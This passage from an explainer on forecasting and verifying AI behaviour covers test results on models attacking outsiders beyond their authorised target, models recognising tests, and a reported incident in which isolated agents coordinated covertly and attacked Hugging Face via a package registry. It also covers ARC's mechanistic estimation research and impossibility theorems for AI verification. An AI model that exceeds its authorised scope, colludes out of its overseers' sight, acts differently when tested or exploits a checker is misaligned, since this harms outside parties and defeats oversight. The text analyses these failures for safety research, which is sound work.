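| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
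| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but their results support different forecasts. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might well go further where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply in those cases. Even for Opus 5.5, zero in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, and the true rate could be higher still because the runs were three repeats of 100 scenarios.

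The table also conflicts with OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra passed that test and GPT-5.6 Sol often failed it, but in AISI's scenarios Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both tests were meant to measure much the same tendency, so a forecaster who had seen only one would have been too confident in ranking the two models.

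One possible reason for the conflict is that models can often detect that they are being tested. In 89% of runs, Astra's written reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so the 32% figure may overstate what the model would do on real systems. The scores of the newer Claude models may err in the opposite direction. References to a possible alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model behaves as intended, appeared in their reasoning far more often than in that of Mythos 5, where they appeared in only 2% of runs. The newer models' low scores may therefore reflect recognition of the test rather than better behaviour in general.

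Testers can reduce this problem by making tests resemble real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by simulating the traffic of its internal coding agents. The report also found that models' reasoning showed signs of treating real work as a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. A model may therefore act during real use as if its actions had no consequences.

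### From one agent to a group

Many agents together carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% took part.

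The group also did things that its members probably could not have done alone. Agents divided the work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the others. A test of one isolated agent could not have revealed this behavior, because the agent would never have received the messages that prompted it.

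Testing agents in isolation can also give misleading forecasts when the agents will interact. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such a message board, and 90% of the other agents join once a board exists. A test of 1,000 isolated agents would find about one offender, which suggests a failure rate of 0.1%. With 1,200 agents that can find each other's messages, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts a board, and then more than a thousand agents take part. The number involved depends mostly on whether any agent starts a board, so multiplying the individual failure rate by the number of agents will almost certainly give the wrong forecast. Testers would have to run groups of agents to forecast how a group will behave.

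### Bad tests or a limit on prediction?

A sceptic could argue that all these failures came from badly designed tests. AISI deliberately gave the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to Cyber Daily, the institute said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Wijk and colleagues report that an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs in OpenAI's tests were impossible to attack in the intended way, and that most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received such a task. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

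The sceptic is right that none of this is evidence of irreducibility. The problem occurred in nine of 43 runs, often enough to be predicted by ordinary testing, without a deep theory of computation. If AISI had first made ten trial runs with Mythos 5 under the same conditions on a sealed network, and the model had behaved the same way there, the chance of seeing the problem at least once would have been about 90%.

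The bad conditions created the opportunity, but the models responded to it very differently. An unsolvable task doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 replays after 16 clarifications that its target was real, or why six of the eight models attacked outsiders in at least some of the 100 new scenarios.

Real users also set impossible tasks and grant more access than they intend. AISI's testers had not expected to need an explicit rule against deceiving outsiders, and the institute said it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Trial runs would have easily shown that the rule was needed, but only if someone had thought to include an unsolvable task and a working connection to the outside world.

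## Estimating an AI model's behaviour without running it

Tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include, but a developer also has the model's weights, which determine how it responds in every situation. A mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour is deduced from its weights, without sampling its outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, wants to make such estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

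The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how many runs could be saved by understanding a model's structure. Suppose a program checks a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. Someone who sees only the final verdicts would need about 10^18 runs to find one catastrophe. But if someone can work out from the structure of the model and the checker that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10^(−18). Measuring the probabilities takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in all. The resulting estimate would be rough, because each condition would appear only about once in a million samples. With a hundred million samples each, the typical error of the product would fall to about 17%.

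The shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If one kind of input set off all three together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC shows the same mistake in a small circuit, (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), whose inputs are fair random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16. But x₂ appears in both brackets, and the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. A good method therefore has to keep track of correlations.

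### One unit by hand

ARC's main result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

If the total follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output of a ReLU unit is

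μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this is 1 × 0.6915 + 2 × 0.3521 = 1.396. Sampling would need about 22,000 random inputs to estimate the same number with a typical error of 0.01.

The formula is exact here because the total is Gaussian. The unit's output is not Gaussian, since many of its values are exactly zero, so the formula can be inaccurate in the next layer. Suppose two units have independent totals with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each has an average output of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A unit in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If it were Gaussian, the average after ReLU would be 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the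 Gaussian estimate is 17% too high.

This problem is smaller in wider networks, because a sum of many independent numbers is close to Gaussian. If the second unit added up 128 such outputs and subtracted 128 others, the same calculation would be wrong by about 0.04%.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend this calculation to whole networks. The simplest version that follows correlations works like this:

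1. Start with the inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated.
2. Apply the weights. If W is the table of weights, μ the list of means and Σ the table of covariances, the new means are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each total as Gaussian and calculate its new mean and variance. For each pair of units, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first total is positive and by the probability that the second is.
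4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), then apply the last set of weights and read off the output's mean.

The rule for pairs in step 3 is only the first term of a series. But in a random network with n units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n, which is 1/16 for n = 256. For two units with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 1/16, the first term is within about 2% of the full value.

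Means and covariances are the first two orders of a family of quantities called cumulants. The third-order cumulant of three units is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it can detect a three-way relationship that no pair of units shows. Every cumulant above the second order is zero for a Gaussian, so the higher orders measure how far a layer departs from a Gaussian. Including them corrects the kind of error in the two-unit example.

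Cumulant propagation carries all the cumulants up to some order K through the network in this way. It is a form of coarse-graining that summarises each layer with a table of cumulants. The tables grow quickly with the order. At width 256, there are about 17 million combinations of three units and 4 billion combinations of four. For cumulants of third order and above, Wu and colleagues found a compact form that needs about n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K, where n is the width.

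They also had to separately treat any cumulant in which the same unit appears more than once. These cumulants can be much larger than the rest, because the covariance between two units shrinks as the network gets wider but a unit's own variance does not. Without this treatment, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

### Results for wide random networks

Suppose we want a typical error of e, in units of the output's standard deviation. Sampling needs 1/e² runs, and each run takes about n² operations for a fixed number of layers, so the total is about n²/e². With cumulants, the squared error is about n^(−K), so we raise K until n^(−K) is at most e². The smallest such K makes n^K at most n/e². The compact version takes about n^K operations, so its running time is on the order of n/e², a factor of n less than sampling. This holds when e² is about 1/n² or smaller. The proof covers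 networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU.

In those experiments, Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion runs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and in some cases the estimates reached the same error as sampling with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

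The method is also better at estimating rare events. One test estimated how often a unit's total exceeded 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. For some events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000, about a hundred times too rare for that many runs to detect, the error was under 30% of the true probability. The method was more accurate than the alternatives for probabilities down to roughly one in 50 million, below which nothing was much better than guessing zero. Ordinary sampling was worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695, because a single occurrence in the sample makes its estimate far too high.

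These results are for untrained networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The amount of arithmetic also understates the running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, since the researchers have made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with the number of layers L as (L/n)^K, while the error from sampling does not depend on L. Going from 4 layers to 32 would then multiply the squared error of the third-order version by 8³ = 512.

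A public contest in 2026 tested this weakness. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to estimate the average outputs of random networks by any method, and predicted that the best methods would avoid sampling entirely. In the first phase, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) by AIcrowd, the contest's host. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers switched from networks with 32 layers of width 256 to networks with 16 layers of width 1,024 to give cumulant methods a better chance.

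Contestants' reports show how large the gap was in the first phase. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes running each network on 66,048 carefully spaced inputs, which gave a squared error of 2.6 × 10^(−7) with 41% of the permitted computation. The most accurate cumulant estimate in the comparison had about 28 times that error and used three times the permitted computation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that one team reduced the squared error of the third-order method by 77%, but the result still had 7.94 times the error of a rule with well-spaced inputs.

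The sampling entries also used the weights, though. The 66,048-input method calculated the first layer's averages exactly from a formula and dropped units that almost always output zero. The first phase is therefore good evidence for combining deduction with sampling in deep networks, and evidence against ARC's prediction that deduction alone would win.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can keep up with sampling for every kind of network, and indeed for every kind of program. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For any network design, the principle says that there is one estimator which works for every choice of weights, provided that it also receives a suitable explanation of those weights. The explanation can be about as long as the weights themselves. For any e, the estimator must then satisfy three requirements:

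1. It takes no more time than about 1/e² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is no larger than the error of sampling with 1/e² runs.
3. It is mechanistic.

Without a further condition, the explanation could just state the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into two parts. The first part is a randomly chosen question, and the estimator must find the average output for that question over all values of the second part. A short explanation cannot list the answers to a vast number of questions, so it must contain more general information about the network.

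The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and nothing known about its structure suggests that it ever outputs anything but 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until it had a reason to expect 1 from the other inputs too. ARC wants this caution, which seems perverse for an ordinary program, because the method should still work on a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

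The case for the principle is that a deviation too large to be chance should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. Over 2^100 inputs, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so ARC argues that something in the circuit must account for it. Several gates might share an input, as in the small circuit above, or only ten of the bits might matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 of their combinations.

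Besides the result for random networks, ARC has found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for a few other random problems, such as estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The general claim is much broader. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let researchers estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the networks' strategies. The researchers would need to know how training had produced the two networks.

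### Programs that have to be run

The principle has a version for universal machines. According to this version, a single estimator can match sampling on the average output of any program, given a suitable explanation of that program. Each program is stopped after a million steps if it has not finished. Such an estimator would also show that the principle holds for every network design, since a universal machine can run any network.

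The principle is compatible with the idea that many programs have no shortcut, because it is about averages over inputs. An average can be easy to work out even when each case is hard. For example, if Rule 30 starts from a random row, each later cell is black with probability one half.

A program that ignores its random input, such as one that computes a single cell of Rule 30's centre column, gives the same output on every run. Sampling it once therefore gives no error, and the principle requires the estimator to have none either. But the principle also allows the estimator about as much time as a run takes, so the estimator can run the program. In this case the principle does not imply that a shortcut exists.

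The explanation can also be as long as the program, and under the principle it only has to exist. It might contain a fact that would take enormous work to discover, like the secret factors in Rivest's time-lock puzzle. An explanation that hard to find would be of little use for AI models, so ARC also proposes a stronger version of the principle. For any procedure that trains a network, a second procedure with access to the training process should be able to build the explanation in about the same time. If so, training and explaining a model would take roughly twice as much computation as training it alone.

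Finally, the principle is only that an estimator can do as well as sampling. Suppose a network's average depends on 1,024 cases that follow no pattern, and there is time to check 512 of them. The best an estimator can do is check 512 different cases and guess one half for each of the rest, which gives a typical error of 1.1 percentage points. Sampling 512 times at random, which can repeat cases, gives 2.2. ARC hopes for large savings on networks with a lot of structure, which it expects trained networks to have.

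### Recurrent networks and one-way functions

Each layer of a random MLP has its own independent weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights to its own previous state at every step, so small correlations can build up. With enough steps, it can also run any program. ARC expects interesting structure to arise by chance far more often in random recurrent networks than in random MLPs, and thinks an estimator for recurrent networks could be major progress towards the general principle. A language model similarly reuses its weights for each token it writes.

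One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, cause a different difficulty. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one. One of ARC's ideas is that if a network has any structure, its weights should have a shorter description from which a computer can quickly recover them, and this description would serve as the explanation. But if a network first applies a one-way function to its own weights and uses the result as its real settings, the settings might follow a simple pattern even though the weights look random. "The weights that produce these settings" would be a short description, but recovering the weights from it would mean reversing the function. ARC concedes that its idea does not work quite as stated, and suggests looking for a short description of the settings instead.

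Someone could also hide a network's structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs would. ARC considers ordinary analysis of the finished weights of such a network hopeless in the worst case. It proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears, which a model's developer can do but someone who receives only the finished model cannot.

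### Trained networks

Training adjusts the weights together, so a few high-order correlations can become more important than all the low-order ones. A method that stops at the third or fourth order would miss them. ARC hopes to use the explanation to choose which correlations the estimator tracks, with a small update after every training step. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the weights after that layer.

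Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a collection of them as test cases, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, according to 4o4 AI's summary, *AlgZoo*. The largest that ARC's researchers say they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Their standard is demanding, because ARC's own *AlgZoo* defines a full explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss.

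#### Compact proofs

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved guarantees about the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running the model on every one proves exactly how accurate it is. The researchers looked for shorter proofs based on how the weights work, for example that the model attends more to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. The computation needed for one such proof grows only as the cube of the size of the range, and 64³ is 262,144. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of how the model worked guaranteed a higher one.

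The main obstacle was the many small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for them all pushing the answer in the same direction. If there are a thousand of them and each can change a total by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for an error of 10. A mechanistic estimate can be based on the presumption that they are independent, in which case they mostly cancel and the typical error is at most about 0.3. This estimate is much tighter, but it has no guarantee because the presumption may be wrong.

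#### Rare outputs of small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens that a model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and allowed each method about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. They ran the models about 4 billion times to find the true probabilities.

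One of their methods split the model's last internal state into two parts and assumed they were independent. By combining each first part with every second part, it turned 65,536 real states into about 4 billion artificial ones, enough to include some that produced very rare outputs. Another method searched for inputs that produced the rare token, then corrected for how unusual those inputs were. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and the search, which runs the model many times, did better than the first method. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights and developed the matching sampling principle, according to the summary of a later talk, *Low probability estimation*.

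#### Estimating large models

A forecast of a large model's behaviour also depends on what its users will ask. The weights don't show how often people want help with homework, so ARC accepts that this has to come from data. It argues that relying on data is less risky here than for the model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped users' questions to mislead the testers.

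*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of ARC's approach, argues that a model's hidden plan to misbehave may contribute nothing to its performance in training, yet the explanation must include that plan while leaving out countless other details that also contribute nothing. In a later reply, Christiano says that ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had the year before, though he does not know whether critics will find them more comforting.

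Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems of a simple kind, but cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks such behaviour very likely has an explanation in principle, but gives less than even odds that finding it is not much harder than training the model. He gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

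## What impossibility theorems say about verifying AI

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong, and it usually covers only an average. A proof of safety would cover every input, but several authors argue that mathematics rules out such proofs for advanced AI. Most of them start from the halting problem, which no program can solve for every program and input. Whether one of their theorems applies to a particular AI system depends on which programs the theorem covers, whether it allows the verifier to make mistakes or give no answer, and whether it sets a time limit.

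### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Behaviour here means only which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One such property is printing 13 for at least one input.

Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. Let Q be a program that prints 13 whatever its input. For any program M and input w, we can write a program N that takes an input y and does the following:

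1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If that run stops, run Q on y and print its output.

If M stops on w, N behaves exactly like Q and prints 13. If M runs for ever, N never prints anything. The checker's verdict on N would therefore show whether M stops on w. That would solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist. The same proof works for any other non-trivial property if exactly one of Q and a program that never prints anything has that property.

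The theorem rules out a single procedure that answers the question correctly for every program. Each program still has a definite yes-or-no answer, and often we can prove which it is. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same construction to harm. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. For any program M and input w, they write a program that runs M on w and then harms humans. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could therefore solve the halting problem. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

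Alfonseca and colleagues use a demanding definition of containment, in which the controller must stop the AI whenever it would cause harm and let it act in every other case. A controller that always switched the AI off would prevent all harm but would not meet this definition. They accept that approximate checks with a small error rate remain possible.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Engineers could also design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines. Even this restriction isn't always necessary, because a universal machine that has no harmful instruction never carries one out, whatever program it runs.

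Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very small Turing machines. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that settled which five-state machines halt, even though no single method can settle this for machines of every size.

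### Yampolskiy's unpredictability claim

Yampolskiy (2019) argues more broadly in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. His proof is that anyone who could predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions. That person would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any person.

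At most, this argument shows that no person can predict every one of the system's decisions unaided. A beginner can predict a superhuman chess program's move when only one move is legal. Someone who ran a copy of the system could predict its decisions without being as smart as it is. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and that the developers of the chess machine Deep Blue could predict it would try to win.

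He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, which does not follow. The developers of a chess program usually cannot predict its moves, but they can prove that it will never make an illegal one.

### Chaitin's theorem and single interactions

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a formal theory can prove lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity only up to some limit. His argument resembles the proof that no program can compute K, except that the program searches through proofs. It applies to any theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. If such a theory proved that some string has a complexity above one million bits, a program could find the first such proof and print the string. If that program is shorter than a million bits, the string's complexity is below one million, which contradicts the proof. The theory therefore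 cannot prove this about any string, although nearly every string of two million bits is that complex.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this theorem to verifiers that certify single interactions rather than whole AI systems. A string x encodes an input, the AI's output and a policy, and x is compliant if the output satisfies the policy for that input. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no sound theory can prove any statement of the form "x is compliant and K(x) > n". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given complexity.

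The corollary does not follow from the theorem. By Chaitin's theorem, the second half of the statement has no proof, so the combined statement has none either, whatever the first half is. Suppose the policy limits a car to 50 km/h, the input is a noisy camera image of several million bits, and the output is a speed of 40 km/h. A checker can certify this interaction by comparing 40 with 50, and can do the same for every other compliant interaction, however complex the image. Some policies are harder to check. If the output is a program and the policy forbids it from ever printing 13, a verifier will miss some compliant cases, but the reason is the halting problem.

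Hasan recommends that every output come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but it would not avoid the corollary if the corollary were true, because a verifier can accept an attached proof only if its theory contains that proof.

### Rulebooks for programs written by an AI

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a valid proof of a similar conclusion about whole programs. In the paper's setup, an AI writes programs, which are forbidden to perform one operation, "open the safe". A gatekeeper decides from the code whether each program may run. The rulebook approves a program only if it has a certificate that a checker can verify in finite time.

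Suppose the rulebook never approves an unsafe program. We can write a program q that contains the rulebook's checker and does the following:

1. Search for a certificate with which the rulebook would approve q.
2. If the search finds one, open the safe.

If such a certificate existed, q would open the safe, and the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. So none exists, and q searches forever without opening the safe. This makes q safe, but the rulebook never approves it. Apart from the checker, q needs only a fixed amount of extra code, so a rulebook of n bits fails to approve some safe program only slightly longer than n bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four small checkers, and the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

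We have just proved that q is safe, assuming the rulebook is sound. A longer rulebook could therefore approve q, but it would fail to approve some other safe program.

The gatekeeper can at least confirm every violation of a prohibition like this one by running the program until it opens the safe. It is harder to verify that a program's published report does not depend on a secret, or that the program eventually answers every request. For these two requirements, no rulebook can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violations.

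Few random programs are unsafe in a way that a short test misses. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program of any length. These results are only weakly reassuring about programs written by an AI, because an AI might write one specifically to pass the test.

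### Undecidable or irreducible?

If a program may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle adapts the proof of the time hierarchy theorem to show that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend T steps, up to a constant factor, on some programs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that checking arbitrary agents over unlimited time is undecidable, but that a finite horizon makes the check efficient. The two results are compatible if the time needed for that check grows with the number of steps in the horizon.

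Only the result with a time limit is close to computational irreducibility. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to answer a question that running the system is certain to settle, such as what state it will be in after a million steps. This differs from undecidability, which concerns questions with no time limit, such as whether a program will ever open the safe, although the two are sometimes mentioned together. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and irreducibility side by side, and Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) write in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* that any sufficiently expressive AI will show "undecidable and irreducible behavior".

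A system can be undecidable without being incompressible, and vice versa. Suppose a universal machine acts only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and idles in between. There is a shortcut to its state after a million steps, which is to simulate only the 20 steps at which it acts. Yet no method can decide, for every starting tape, whether the machine will ever stop. Rivest's time-lock puzzle is the opposite case. Solvers are certain to have the answer after a known number of squarings, but nobody knows a faster way without the secret factors.

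### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a proof of safety can remain valid when an AI rewrites itself. The first part of the paper uses Rice's theorem and related results to argue that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every sufficiently expressive system. The second part treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version, under these assumptions:

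1. The next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, not on its text.
2. A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
3. The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

A program that never answers has the property "the next version is safe if and only if this one is", and a safe program whose next version is unsafe lacks it. Rice's theorem therefore applies, and no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its next version has the same safety status.

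Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This does not follow, because the theorem covers all programs and a certificate is needed for only one. For example, suppose a program receives a whole number and is safe if it always answers with a number from 0 to 100. Each new version answers input 0 with 1, and answers every other input y as the old version answered y − 1. There is one exception: if the old version answered input 0 with 7, the new one answers it with 101. (If the old version gave no answer to input 0, neither does the new one.)

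This rule meets all three assumptions, since it makes the program that always answers 7 unsafe. Another program starts by always answering 0. After k modifications it answers 1 to the first k inputs and 0 to the rest, so its behaviour never stops changing. It never answers 7, so the exception never applies and every version is safe.

The paper also argues that one AI cannot reliably supervise another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. This overlooks that checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. Lean's checker uses no number theory beyond what is in the files, yet it checked 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. A simple supervisor can check a much more capable system if that system has to supply proofs.

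| Result | What it covers | What the verifier must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs | Always answer correctly | None |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs and inputs | Always answer correctly | None |
| Yampolskiy | All decisions of a smarter system | Predict each one exactly | None stated |
| Hasan | Single interactions | Prove compliance and high complexity together | None |
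| Pérez-Acle, rulebooks | All programs | Approve every safe one and no unsafe one | None |
| Pérez-Acle, with a deadline | All programs | Always answer correctly | T steps |
| Gumbau Mezquita, self-modification | All programs, under one rule | Always answer correctly | None |

### Proving one system safe

The proof about the self-modifying program relies on an invariant, a property that remains true throughout a run. Here the invariant is that every answer is 0 or 1. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the general method, which is to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it rules out any violation. Each part concerns a single state or step, so a short proof can cover infinitely many runs. In 2009 researchers published a proof that the code of the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification.

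Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given theory. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in that theory and opens the safe if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the program never opens the safe. But proving this within the theory would prove the theory's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Other safety proofs may exist but be very hard to find. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Proving it safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture.

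Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state they can reach, but this is rarely practical. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Designing for proof, and refusing the rest

Designers can make a proof more likely by planning for it from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned, and requiring that it always halts. If a program always halts, anyone can check a single case by running it, but that does not settle every case. For example, a program could take a number n, run a machine M for n steps, and print 13 if M has stopped by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it prints 13 for some n requires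 deciding whether M ever halts, which is the halting problem.

The system must therefore rely mostly on the proved operations, and the property must still hold when they are combined. This is easy for "never opens the safe", since a sequence of steps that each leave it closed also leaves it closed. It is harder for "does not mislead", because two true statements can be misleading together. Designers also have to give up any capability they cannot build from the approved operations.

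A verifier can also reject any program it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the verifier only has to be right about the programs it approves. Linux's eBPF verifier works this way on small programs that run inside the kernel. Such a verifier rejects some safe programs too. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny machines, a crude rule approved only machines with no forbidden instruction. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better verifier would approve more of them, but every proof takes time to find and check. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a self-modifying system would have to stop after each change and wait to be verified again.

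Many properties that people care about have no formal definition. Alfonseca and colleagues could treat harm as a single named operation, but no instruction in a real system is called "harm humans". Developers can prove a substitute property, such as that a program contacts only listed addresses, but someone can still do harm through a listed address. Pérez-Acle advises writing requirements that a finite record can confirm, such as "publishes a signed statement before acting". This makes compliance easier to check but does not ensure that the statement is true or the action harmless.

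Kang and Kim also examine what could go wrong after a successful proof. The proof checker may have a bug. Lean's developers recently fixed three errors that AI testing had found, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement. The underlying theory may be inconsistent, although this is unlikely for one that mathematicians have studied for a century. The formal definition of safety may not match what people meant by safety.

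Finally, the deployed system may differ from the model in the proof. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. According to Kang and Kim, the tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof based on that assumption would not have stopped them.
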